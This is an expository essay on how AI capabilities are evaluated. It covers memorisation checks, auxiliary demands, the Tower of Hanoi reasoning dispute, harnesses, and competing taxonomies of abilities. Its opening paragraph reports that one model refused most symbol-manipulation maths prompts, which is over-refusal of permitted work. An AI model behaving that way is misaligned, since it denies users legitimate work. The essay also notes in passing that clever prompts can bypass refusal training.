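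GPT-5.4, at a very high reasoning setting, lost 3% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but Golikov and colleagues say this is because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols, which doesn't show how well it can do mathematics.

Neither the large drops nor the small ones show whether the models used a shortcut. All the models coped fairly well with changes of wording, and the open ones did worst when a transformation broke words into separate characters. They may have failed to decode the text and never reached the mathematics. A small drop doesn't rule out memory, because the answer never changes and a model that decodes a problem it saw in training can still recall the answer. Golikov and colleagues kept the numbers the same on purpose, since a model that fails with new numbers may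 have made an arithmetic slip. With the numbers unchanged, GPT-5.4's result shows that it can handle unusual presentation, but doesn't show how much it remembered.

Models from the first half of 2026 therefore still score lower when tasks are changed in some ways. The drop is small for the best models on transformed text when they reason at length, and large for most models on altered riddles when they don't. No experiment here tested the same models on the same riddles with and without extended reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the reasoning and how much from the items.

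### What if a system passes every variant?

If a model passed every altered riddle, story and problem that anyone could devise, it wouldn't be obvious what a sceptic meant by saying that it still lacked the ability. Hernández-Orallo describes a related habit, known among AI researchers as the "AI effect", in which people often stop regarding a task as an AI problem once a machine has solved it without full-fledged intelligence.

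De Haan and colleagues take a functional view, which they trace to Turing, and treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. On this view, nothing would be left of the sceptic's claim. They add that Ullman's criticism still makes sense, because the lack of real understanding showed up in the models' answers. Burden connects his account of capabilities to a similar analysis by Harding and Sharadin, who say a model can do something if it succeeds when its output is best described as directed at doing it. A model that relies on a shortcut, passing the standard false-belief test but failing when the bag is transparent, has failed on the functional view too.

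Others hold that it matters how the system gets its answers. Fascendini and colleagues cite Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, for the point that correct outputs are only a first step towards understanding intelligent behaviour, since they reveal little about the process behind them. Sanghi and Dowe report that in the 1990s Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed requiring a machine to have a compressed representation of the subject as well as pass Turing's test. Hernández-Orallo lists two abilities separately if they could conceivably rely on different mechanisms.

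Addition shows why compression might matter. A program could add any two three-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a table with 900 × 900, or 810,000, entries. For ten-digit numbers, the table would need about 8 × 10^19 entries, far too many to store. A few lines of code that carry digits would handle both. Nobody could tell the two programs apart by their answers to three-digit sums, but only the second would also work on longer numbers. As the range of possible items grows, memorising them becomes impractical, and a system that keeps succeeding must be using some structure the items share. In practice, a system that met the functional standard on a wide enough range of items would probably also meet Dowe and Hájek's.

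The two views differ more clearly when testing is limited, as it always is. Anyone who reads the code of Sanghi and Dowe's program can see, without testing it, that it will fail on kinds of questions it has no rule for. Hernández-Orallo calls this "white-box" evaluation and notes that it becomes difficult, if not impossible, as systems grow more complex. Evaluators of large language models mostly have to rely on behaviour.

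The functional view fits better with the definition of a cognitive ability, which does not require any particular mechanism. Knowing the mechanism is still useful as evidence of how a model will do on untried items. A sceptic who says that a successful model lacks theory of mind should be predicting that the model will fail on some new story, which other researchers can test by writing such stories. If the sceptic expects no such failure, they are claiming only that the model does the task differently from people, which may well be true but does not mean that it lacks the ability.

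## Can a system have the ability and fail the task?

Burden imagines giving a written intelligence test to a dog. The dog scores zero because it cannot read or write, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. An evaluator who took the score at face value would conclude that the dog lacks an ability the test never measured. This is the opposite of crediting a system with an ability it doesn't have because it passed a test by using a shortcut.

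### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has slipped, but still knows the past tense of "swim". The same speaker may lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because working memory runs out. But someone who speaks only English fails to follow Mandarin because they don't know the language.

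*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, which psychologists routinely use when they study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating object, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

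Removing a constraint can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but did not learn its syntax. Firestone concludes that, after this experiment, we can be more confident that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

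Machines have their own constraints. An image classifier may label a meaningless pattern "armadillo", which no person would do, but the classifier often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that the picture shows nothing. Firestone suggests giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each.

*Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* (2016) defines competence slightly differently, as what one can do under amenable conditions. This definition suits machines better because an evaluator can change a test's conditions far more easily than read a model's knowledge from its internal workings.

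### Auxiliary demands

An auxiliary demand is something an item requires besides the ability the evaluator wants to test, such as understanding the instructions. It differs from the difficulty of the tested ability itself. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand on reading without changing the arithmetic.

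Hu and Frank gave 13 open language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, a less demanding and a more demanding test of each ability. To test word prediction, they showed a model a passage without its last word and measured the probability it assigned to that word. In the more demanding version, they put the passage inside a question about which word was most likely to come next and measured the same probability, so the model also had to understand the question. For grammar, the less demanding test compared the probabilities the model assigned to a correct and an incorrect sentence, and the more demanding one asked the model which sentence was better.

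Researchers compared how models perform when they choose between given answers and when they write their own, using two kinds of reasoning problems. One kind involved patterns in grids of digits. The other involved questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, how much does the coat cost? The tempting answer is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

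The less demanding methods generally gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. This narrowing was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and digit patterns, but not for the questions with a tempting answer. The Pythia family of models mostly did not follow the trend. Hu and Frank also tested one model on word prediction and digit patterns at ten points during training, and the less demanding methods revealed both abilities earlier.

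Some of the gap in the reasoning tests could be luck, because a model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, while one that has to write an answer will almost never guess it. The word-prediction results do not have this problem because both methods measure the probability of the same word. Those results also showed the clearest interaction with model size. But none of these models had been further trained to follow instructions, so they probably had more difficulty with questions than a current chatbot would.

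Later work found a similar problem in the n-back task, a memory test in which the test-taker sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5 got worse as n rose from 1 to 3, and attributed this to a human-like limit on working memory. Hu and Lewis (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, tested a range of open models and found that poor scores came at least partly from failing to understand the task or keep to it. The errors can help distinguish these explanations, because a model that has forgotten the letters should make scattered mistakes, while one that has switched to the 1-back task should give answers that are correct for 1-back.

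### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a failure that looked like a limit on reasoning itself. They tested models that reason at length before answering, using four puzzles that can be made larger one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Checker Jumping involves swapping two sets of checkers, and Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

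PPC Land's *Apple study exposes fundamental limits in AI reasoning models through puzzle tests* reports that ordinary models did better than reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but its accuracy fell to almost nothing somewhere between eight and ten disks. But it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The Decoder's *Apple study finds a fundamental scaling limitation in reasoning models' thinking abilities* adds that the models reasoned less once the puzzles passed a certain size, and that their accuracy still collapsed when the researchers gave them the steps of the solution.

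*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within days and attributed the models' failures to the design of the experiment. It objected that the models had to write out every move, and that the full list for a large Tower of Hanoi is longer than any answer they can produce. It also noted that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The original researchers had included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures.

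The objection about length rests partly on arithmetic. Solving a tower of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the table assumes each move takes ten. The last two columns show the probability that a model gets every move right if it gets each one right 99.9% or 99% of the time.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens | No slips at 99.9% per move | No slips at 99% per move |
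|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.36 | 0.00003 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A 64,000-token limit leaves room to list the moves for up to 12 disks. It therefore rules out 15 disks but does not by itself explain a collapse at eight or ten, although the model's reasoning also uses tokens. Occasional errors could explain more of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would usually solve five disks and almost never solve ten, even if it understood both puzzles equally well.

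*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also reports that models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list short, which suggests that they stopped before they ran out of space. When asked for a short program to print the moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks. This is good evidence that they had learned the procedure, but weaker evidence that they could work it out themselves, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks.

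Neither objection explains why the models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has a short solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of this puzzle in training.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in July 2025, repeated two of the puzzles. The models could solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time instead of in one very long answer, but they still had trouble at around eight disks. When the researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The critics were therefore right about the large River Crossing puzzles, but only partly right about the Tower of Hanoi. The number of pairs is also a poor measure of difficulty. With a boat for four, any number of pairs can cross by repeating a short pattern, so 100 pairs may be easier than three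 pairs with a boat for two.

The long list of moves is an auxiliary demand if the puzzle is meant to test whether a model can find a plan. But if the goal is to test whether a model can carry out a thousand steps without a mistake, reliable execution is the ability being measured, and the Tower of Hanoi results show a real weakness in the models of early 2025.

### The model and its harness

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory during a test. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark of unfamiliar computer games with a standard harness, which the evaluator uses for every developer's models. The same model scores 95% with its own developer's harness, which decides what to keep in the model's context (the text it can take into account at one time) as a long task goes on.

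An evaluator comparing models with the same equipment would use the 60% score. But the 95% score is hard to dismiss as evidence that the model can solve the games, since both tests used the same model. How much credit the model should get depends on what the harness contributed. If the benchmark is meant to test how well a system works out unfamiliar rules, the harness removes an auxiliary demand by keeping useful notes within reach. If the benchmark is also meant to test how well a model keeps track of what it has tried, the harness did part of the task being measured.

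Burnell and colleagues would avoid this division by evaluating the system as a whole, including any built-in tools. They argue that isolating the core model will become increasingly impractical, because developers often don't disclose how a system works and its parts may be hard to separate. A score for the model alone would also become less informative about how the system performs in use. They add that the human brain also has modules with different but connected functions.

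Burnell and colleagues admit that this approach has awkward consequences. The intelligence we attribute to a model would depend on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues say evaluators will have to consider this for each test, and that people who provide the human baseline should at least have the same tools.

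Giving people the same tools as the AI system makes the comparison fairer, but with internet access both groups would be taking a test of search rather than memory. To measure memory, an evaluator has to switch the search tool off, even if every customer will use the system with it on. Testing the whole system is useful to a buyer, but finding out which ability is weak requires tests with parts of the harness removed or replaced.

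### What it is for a model to have a capability

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes a definition meant to account for both hidden abilities and shortcuts. It starts from the old philosophical idea that someone is able to do a thing if they would succeed on trying. In the paper's version, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X. The paper calls producing such output "trying" for convenience and does not assume that models have intentions.

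Background conditions include the prompt, the method for choosing each word of the output, and most of the harness. Harding and Sharadin take the model itself to be the mathematical function that its parameters define. They regard this boundary as largely a convention and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all of a model's evaluations should count as part of it. A complex arrangement that chains many calls to a model may count as a new model. This brings their view closer to that of Burnell and colleagues than their definition first suggests.

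To check whether a model is trying to add, an evaluator can make the same two kinds of change that help to expose memorised answers. A model that answers "57" to 23 + 34 should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "plus" replaces "+". If the prompt also told the model to output 57 whatever the question, it would fail the first check because its answer would stay at 57, and its correct answer to 23 + 34 would be a coincidence.

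The test procedure follows from the definition. The evaluator gives the model many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the answers that were not attempts, and looks for a set of conditions in which the remaining answers are reliably right. The evaluator should decide in advance what counts as an attempt. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 sums and gets 57 right. Its raw score is 57%, but it succeeds on 95% of its attempts. If it attempts only five and gets them all right, its success rate is 100%, but this is much weaker evidence of ability, since a model that was right 55% of the time would do the same about once in twenty tests. Harding and Sharadin are right to warn against claims based on a narrow range of attempts, because a model might attempt only the easy sums.

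This distinction helps with models trained to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly changes how often a model tries, and leaves its chance of success when it does try intact. As evidence, they note that clever prompts can get around the refusals and that a little further training can undo them. A model that always refuses is a problem for the definition. If no prompt could make a model attempt hate speech, it would be odd to say that it was able to produce any, even if it would succeed if it tried. They reply that the definition can also require the attempt to be practically available to the model.

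On the Tower of Hanoi, a model that stops after 50 moves and says the list is too long has not attempted the full list, so the evaluator should discard its answer. A model that puts a large disk on a small one halfway through has probably attempted the full list and failed. Counting the two kinds of answer separately would show how much of the disputed collapse in accuracy came from models stopping early.

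Harding and Sharadin would compare models by testing each in the conditions where it does best, rather than in identical conditions, since the same prompt may hinder one model more than another. On this view, the developer's own harness is a legitimate way to measure the model that scored 95% on the games, provided that the harness doesn't solve the games for the model. A fair comparison would also give rival models the harnesses that suit them. Testing with the standard harness instead shows which model does best with a harness that none of the developers chose.

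### When can we test an excuse?

If a model counts as having an ability when it succeeds under some favourable conditions, anyone who claims it has the ability can excuse any failure by saying that the right conditions have not been found yet. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, a model lacks a capability if no set of conditions brings it out, but nobody can try every prompt and harness. One success can therefore be stronger evidence for an ability than twenty failures are against it. Someone who would never give up the claim, however, is no longer predicting anything about what the model will do.

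An excuse for failure is testable when the person offering it names a constraint and predicts what will happen once someone removes it. For example, the claim that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech implied that the chimpanzee Nim would master sign language, but he did not.

A test that removes a constraint should not also supply the ability being tested. Suppose a model that takes both images and text fails questions about trends in charts, and someone argues that it merely misreads the labels. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes measuring performance with no help, with correct results from the earlier steps, and with false results from those steps. If the model scores 40% unaided and 90% with the correct labels, the argument is a good one. If the score rises only to 45%, misreading was not the main problem. The false labels show how much wrong information affects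 the model's answers. It would also help to give the correct labels to a system known to be bad at judging trends. If that system also scores 90%, the labels make it possible to answer the questions without being good at judging trends.

The evaluator should retest all the items, not only the ones the model failed. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model can fail a single item because of an unstable answer, ambiguous wording or an error in reading its output. If a model has a random 50% chance of solving each item, it will pass about half of its failed items on a second attempt, even if the evaluator's changes have no effect. Retesting only those items will therefore make the model appear to have a hidden ability.

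When a model can do a task only after further training, it is harder to say whether it already had the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Harding and Sharadin treat training as producing a different model, but they accept that success after a very small amount of training is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. There is no sharp line between a small amount of training and a large one, so reporting how much the model needed is more informative than saying only that it had the ability all along.

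An ability that appears only in rare conditions matters more to some people than to others. A company that buys a system gains little from a skill its staff will never manage to bring out. For someone worried about misuse, a single prompt that brings out a harmful ability may be enough to cause concern, so Harding and Sharadin allow a lower threshold of reliability for harmful capabilities.

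## How is it decided which abilities there are?

An evaluator who wants to test a model's memory first has to decide what counts as memory, because the result can depend on the definition. Knowing what happened at the Congress of Vienna, recalling what a user said yesterday and reversing a list of digits all involve retaining information, but a model can be good at one and bad at another. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* gave OpenAI's GPT-5 9 points out of 10 for general knowledge, 4 for working memory, 4 for retrieving stored knowledge and 0 for storing new information over the long term.

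An evaluator has to define an ability before choosing tests for it, so more testing would not settle which abilities there are. This step, called conceptualisation, means saying what the ability includes, what it leaves out and how it differs from similar abilities. If two teams skip it, they may mean different things by "memory", and one can correctly report that a model has a good memory while the other correctly reports that it has a bad one.

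### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

The best-known list of human abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) hierarchy, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three levels. The bottom level contains many narrow abilities, such as induction, spatial scanning and associative memory (the ability to link unrelated pieces of information). The middle level contains about ten broad abilities, and the top level contains a single general factor, g.

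Psychologists built the hierarchy through factor analysis. Tests whose scores correlate strongly suggest a narrow ability, narrow abilities that tend to go together suggest a broad one, and g reflects the tendency of people who are good at one broad ability to be good at the others. In the version that Hernández-Orallo sets out, the broad abilities are:

- fluid intelligence, used on unfamiliar problems
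- crystallised intelligence, which draws on acquired knowledge
- quantitative reasoning
- reading and writing
- short-term memory
- long-term storage and retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- processing speed
- reaction and decision speed

*A Definition of AGI* calls CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and says that by the 2000s almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals followed it, explicitly or implicitly. This wide use is a sign of success, but it also weakens later evidence for the theory, because it is not very surprising that scores fall into ten groups when test-makers write their tests to fit ten abilities.

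### When are two abilities distinct?

CHC separates abilities by correlations among people. Two abilities count as distinct to the extent that people who are good at one are not reliably good at the other. Hernández-Orallo warns that this method can go wrong when the test-taker is a machine. It may merge abilities that are essentially different but happen to go together in humans, or split similar abilities because they depend on different genes or parts of the brain in humans.

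GPT-4 is an example of the first error. Anyone who can write a clear essay can almost certainly say which letter is missing from "do_r", so human scores give little reason to treat these as separate abilities. *A Definition of AGI* puts both under reading and writing, but it gave GPT-4 full marks for writing and none for letters, partly because the model had trouble looking inside tokens. Memory may be an example of the second error. Burnell and colleagues point out that short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain and may not be relevant to AI systems. A model that has a whole conversation in its context might look up a number from the first line in much the same way as a number from the last.

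Another approach is to count abilities as distinct when they rely on different mechanisms. In people, much of the evidence comes from brain damage. Some patients with amnesia can learn a new skill although they cannot remember practising it, and Burnell and colleagues cite such findings to separate learning a procedure from learning facts. This approach is harder to apply to machines because their mechanisms change from one design to the next. Computers first reached human level at chess and Go by different methods, so the two games would count as separate abilities, but AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, later learned both by the same method, so they would count as one.

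Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold used a more general criterion in 2019. They counted two abilities as distinct if a system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one while failing at the other. A simple robot vacuum cleaner can find its way around a flat without recognising anything in it, and an image classifier can recognise a sofa but can't move. Navigation and visual processing therefore count as distinct, even if they are closely linked in people.

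This criterion does not depend on one species or one kind of machine, but it is very permissive. We can easily imagine a program that plays chess but not Go, or one that adds but cannot multiply, so applied strictly, the criterion would make almost every task an ability. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges a tension between keeping abilities distinct and keeping their number manageable, and says he and Vold looked for a compromise.

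The criterion also works poorly when one ability depends on another but not the reverse. It is easy to imagine a program that can add but not multiply, but hard to imagine one that can do long multiplication but not add. Listing the two abilities side by side as if they were independent would be misleading. Burnell and colleagues handle this sensibly by calling problem solving a composite faculty, because it relies heavily on planning, reasoning and learning. A system might reason well and still solve problems badly, but it could hardly solve many problems without reasoning.

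An actual system that has one ability and lacks another is better evidence that the two are separate than an imagined system, provided that the failure is attributed to the right ability. GPT-4's trouble with letters could be a weakness in spelling or in perceiving text, much as a person with blurred vision may misread a word they know how to spell. Burnell and colleagues classify such difficulties under text perception, an ability they added for AI systems because people have no direct equivalent. Researchers have also applied factor analysis to the scores of AI systems, using correlations among models instead of correlations among people.

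### Four taxonomies for AI

Hernández-Orallo and Vold started from five lists. One consisted of human abilities, one of topics in research on animal cognition, and one of the main areas covered by a leading AI journal. The other two were proposals for what a generally intelligent machine should be able to do. They matched synonyms and related terms across the lists and ended up with 14 abilities:

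- memory
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- mind modelling and social interaction
- metacognition, or judging one's own abilities and chances of success

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, wanted a list of AI abilities that officials could use to think about jobs and education. In June 2025 it published nine indicators, developed with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. Vision, robotic intelligence and the manipulation of objects concern the physical world. The other six indicators cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition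 and critical thinking (as one indicator), and knowledge, learning and memory (also as one). Each indicator has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago to full human equivalence. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the indicators are based on formal tests where these existed and on expert judgement elsewhere. The OECD also drafted an indicator of consciousness but left it out of the release.

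*A Definition of AGI* adapts CHC more directly. Its ten domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. But it splits long-term storage and retrieval, a single ability in Carroll's version, into two, and combines his two speed abilities into one.

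In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a list of ten faculties, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (which regulate behaviour in pursuit of a goal). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite.

| Taxonomy | Source | Criterion for including or separating abilities | Size | Omissions |
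|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) | Human psychology, animal cognition, AI research | A system could conceivably master one and fail at the other | 14 abilities | Processing speed, smell |
| OECD (2025) | Human psychology, abilities used in jobs | Expert judgement | 9 indicators | Consciousness; no separate scale for reasoning, attention or hearing |
| *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) | CHC | Mainly correlations among people | 10 domains | Motor skills, touch |
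| Burnell and colleagues (March 2026) | Psychology, neuroscience, cognitive science | Evidence that a faculty matters for intelligent behaviour, described by what it accomplishes | 10 faculties | Speed, creativity, and propensities such as willingness to take risks |

The omissions reflect disagreements. Speed makes up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*. Hernández-Orallo and Vold leave it out because they do not regard it as an ability. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time, but exclude it because it also depends on hardware and network connections. They would measure it separately on every kind of task. Creativity has its own OECD indicator, but Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate it objectively, because judging whether a new idea is good is highly subjective. They would instead test processes that contribute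 to it, such as switching between ways of thinking.

### Memory in four taxonomies

The next table places four simple feats in each taxonomy. The placements follow the published descriptions, but a few are judgement calls because the descriptions overlap.

| Feat | Hernández-Orallo and Vold | OECD | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing a historical fact | Memory | Knowledge, learning and memory | General knowledge | Memory |
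| Learning which name goes with a face | Memory or learning | Knowledge, learning and memory | Long-term memory storage | Learning |
| Recalling yesterday's conversation | Memory | Knowledge, learning and memory | Long-term memory storage | Memory |
| Reversing a list of digits mentally | No obvious place | Knowledge, learning and memory | Working memory | Executive functions |

The OECD groups all four feats together, while *A Definition of AGI* spreads them over three domains and adds a fourth for retrieval. Burnell and colleagues separate learning from memory by how each can fail. A system that recalls old facts but cannot take in new ones has a problem with learning, and one that takes in a fact and later loses it has a problem with memory. They admit the two may be hard to tell apart in a test. They place working memory outside memory, despite its name, because it also requires attention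 and sometimes reasoning.

The delay before a test can also determine which ability it is taken to measure. *A Definition of AGI* uses questions about a film just watched to test working memory, and a request to describe the main conflict of a film from last weekend to test long-term storage. People probably use different processes for these two tasks, but for a model that can keep the entire film in its context, the main difference may be whether the context has been cleared in between.

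*A Definition of AGI* calls the use of long contexts to make up for missing long-term storage a "capability contortion". It argues that such workarounds take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information. Someone who cares only about results could reply that a model that remembers what it needs to has a memory, whatever the mechanism. The claim about long tasks is the more useful part of the objection because evaluators can test for that failure.

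The boundaries between abilities affect the final score. *A Definition of AGI* weights its ten domains equally, so the three with "memory" in their names account for 30% of the total and reasoning for only 10%. GPT-5 scored 57% overall. Combining the three memory domains into one and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would raise its score to about 65% with the same results. *A Definition of AGI* accepts that other weightings could be reasonable and recommends reporting the whole profile along with the total.

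Each entry in a profile is also a summary, so it can still hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues mention averaging the tasks within a faculty as the simplest way to score it. Working memory is one of six parts of their executive functions faculty, so a system with almost no working memory could still get a respectable score for executive functions if it did well on the other five. *A Definition of AGI* treats working memory as a separate domain, so its profile would show this weakness.

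Definitions of reasoning also differ. *A Definition of AGI* includes planning and theory of mind in reasoning. Burnell and colleagues assign planning to executive functions and theory of mind to social cognition, and they classify solving novel problems by finding patterns as problem solving. The OECD has no indicator for reasoning and covers it mostly under problem solving and language. Two groups could therefore disagree about whether a model reasons well even when they are describing the same results.

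### Names and circular definitions

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, as one might with "reasoning" in these taxonomies. The jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because their names do. For example, "mind modelling" in one list and "theory of mind" in another are largely the same ability, and fluid intelligence in CHC is close to what *A Definition of AGI* calls on-the-spot reasoning.

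A single taxonomy can also treat the same problem inconsistently. Language models sometimes state falsehoods as facts, which researchers call hallucination. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* has three scales that are relevant to this problem. It places a solution at level 5 of the knowledge scale, and critical thinking, which should help, at level 5 of the language scale. But it places the critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD attributes the discrepancy to experts' different views of how hard the problem is, and says that it may need to harmonise the scales.

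To avoid disputes about words, an evaluator might try defining planning as whatever a certain set of planning puzzles measures. Under that definition, saying that a model does well on the puzzles because it can plan means only that it does well because it has whatever makes systems do well on them.

*A Definition of AGI* runs some risk of this. It specifies abilities through collections of tasks, and a system that can do all of them scores 100%. It distinguishes a task from a dataset, and treats success on a dataset as usually necessary but not sufficient for solving the task. This helps avoid crediting a system that has only learned one benchmark. But the paper also aims to find out whether AI systems have the "underlying" abilities that people have, and if an ability were only a collection of tasks, nothing would underlie it.

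Circularity is harmless when a score only summarises results. A system with full marks for planning can do the listed planning tasks, which is worth knowing. Circularity becomes a problem when someone uses the score to explain those results or to predict results on other tasks. Explaining or predicting results requires a description of the ability that applies to tasks outside the original set, so that a prediction can turn out to be wrong.

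Hernández-Orallo proposes using rubrics, which are written criteria for deciding whether a task requires an ability. His and Vold's description of planning includes anticipating the consequences of actions and working out the best course. Before any system has tried the task, a rater could use this description to judge that loading a lorry for ten deliveries requires planning, since the parcels to be delivered first should be loaded last. If systems that plan well on other tasks then load the lorry no better than other systems, despite having everything else the job requires, either the rubric is wrong or "planning" does not name a single ability. Later researchers developed rubrics into scales that grade how much of an ability a task demands.

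Deciding which abilities there are takes judgement, even with a rubric. The OECD's scale for metacognition, by Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen, describes how much metacognition a task demands, without referring to people or AI systems. They tried it on questions from three benchmarks. But the OECD reports that metacognition overlaps with other reasoning and is hard to isolate, and that existing evaluations often confuse a task's complexity with its demand for metacognition. For example, a hard sum may take many steps without requiring anyone to doubt their own knowledge.

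### Broad and narrow abilities

A broad ability is useful because many tasks depend on it, but its breadth also makes it hard to test on its own. Burnell and colleagues list contrast detection, the ability to tell light areas of an image from dark ones, as one small part of perception. An evaluator can test it with little interference from other abilities, but the result is almost no help in predicting whether a system can run a meeting. Running a meeting depends directly on social cognition, but a test of social cognition will also involve language, memory and probably perception.

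Systems with different abilities can get the same rating in a broad category. The OECD put both ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT had a strong memory for social information but no body and little perception of social cues. AIBO had a body and basic perception but was much weaker at solving social problems. A reader can't tell from the level alone whether a system would be better at greeting a visitor or settling an argument.

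Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate each faculty so that evaluators can diagnose weaknesses precisely. Hernández-Orallo thinks it is hard to build a test that measures only one ability in every kind of system. He prefers to link each test to several abilities and each ability to several tests, which would also let evaluators reuse existing benchmarks. For example, a story about a false belief would provide evidence about both language comprehension and mind modelling, and a plain reading test would help evaluators tell the two apart.

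Hernández-Orallo's argument is stronger for broad abilities. Burnell and colleagues define their two composite faculties as combinations of others, so no task could isolate them. *A Definition of AGI* praises psychological tests for isolating distinct abilities, but it also acknowledges that several of its own tests measure abilities in combination. Understanding a film, for instance, takes vision, hearing and working memory. Evaluators can still reasonably aim to isolate narrower abilities, because they can remove most of a task's other demands.

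### What a system accomplishes, and how

Burnell and colleagues define faculties by what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. They would therefore judge memory by how much information a system can retain, for how long and how accurately, whether it keeps the information in its parameters or in a file of notes. This definition answers the objection that people and machines work differently. It answers less well the objection that the categories come from human research, because accomplishments can be grouped in many ways and they chose a grouping that makes sense for people.

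They also do not keep to the principle throughout. They say that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, which restricts how a system reaches its conclusions. Executive functions include suppressing a habitual response, which is also a process. An evaluator can sometimes turn a process into an observable result. For example, a model that gives the familiar answer to an altered riddle has failed to suppress it. The restriction on pattern matching is harder to test this way, because a model could solve a familiar kind of problem by either reasoning or matching patterns. The evaluator would have to use problems so unfamiliar that pattern matching would not be enough.

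Burnell and colleagues do not claim that their taxonomy is definitive. They think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines, and note that AI systems already have capabilities that people lack, such as perceiving with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The OECD says that it may extend its scales to capabilities beyond human scope. It argues that human categories are practical because human abilities change slowly, so the scales should stay meaningful while AI changes fast, and because officials can relate the scales to the work people do. OECD (2026) has since mapped the indicators to occupations to estimate which jobs are most exposed to different kinds of AI.

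These are good reasons for a labour ministry to use the OECD's list. They matter less to an engineer who wants to know why a model keeps losing track of a long project. The engineer would learn more from separate scores for storing, retrieving and manipulating information than from one score for "knowledge, learning and memory". A taxonomy can therefore suit one purpose and not another, but some taxonomies are still better than others. Separating two abilities is useful only if a system's scores on them sometimes predict success on different tasks.

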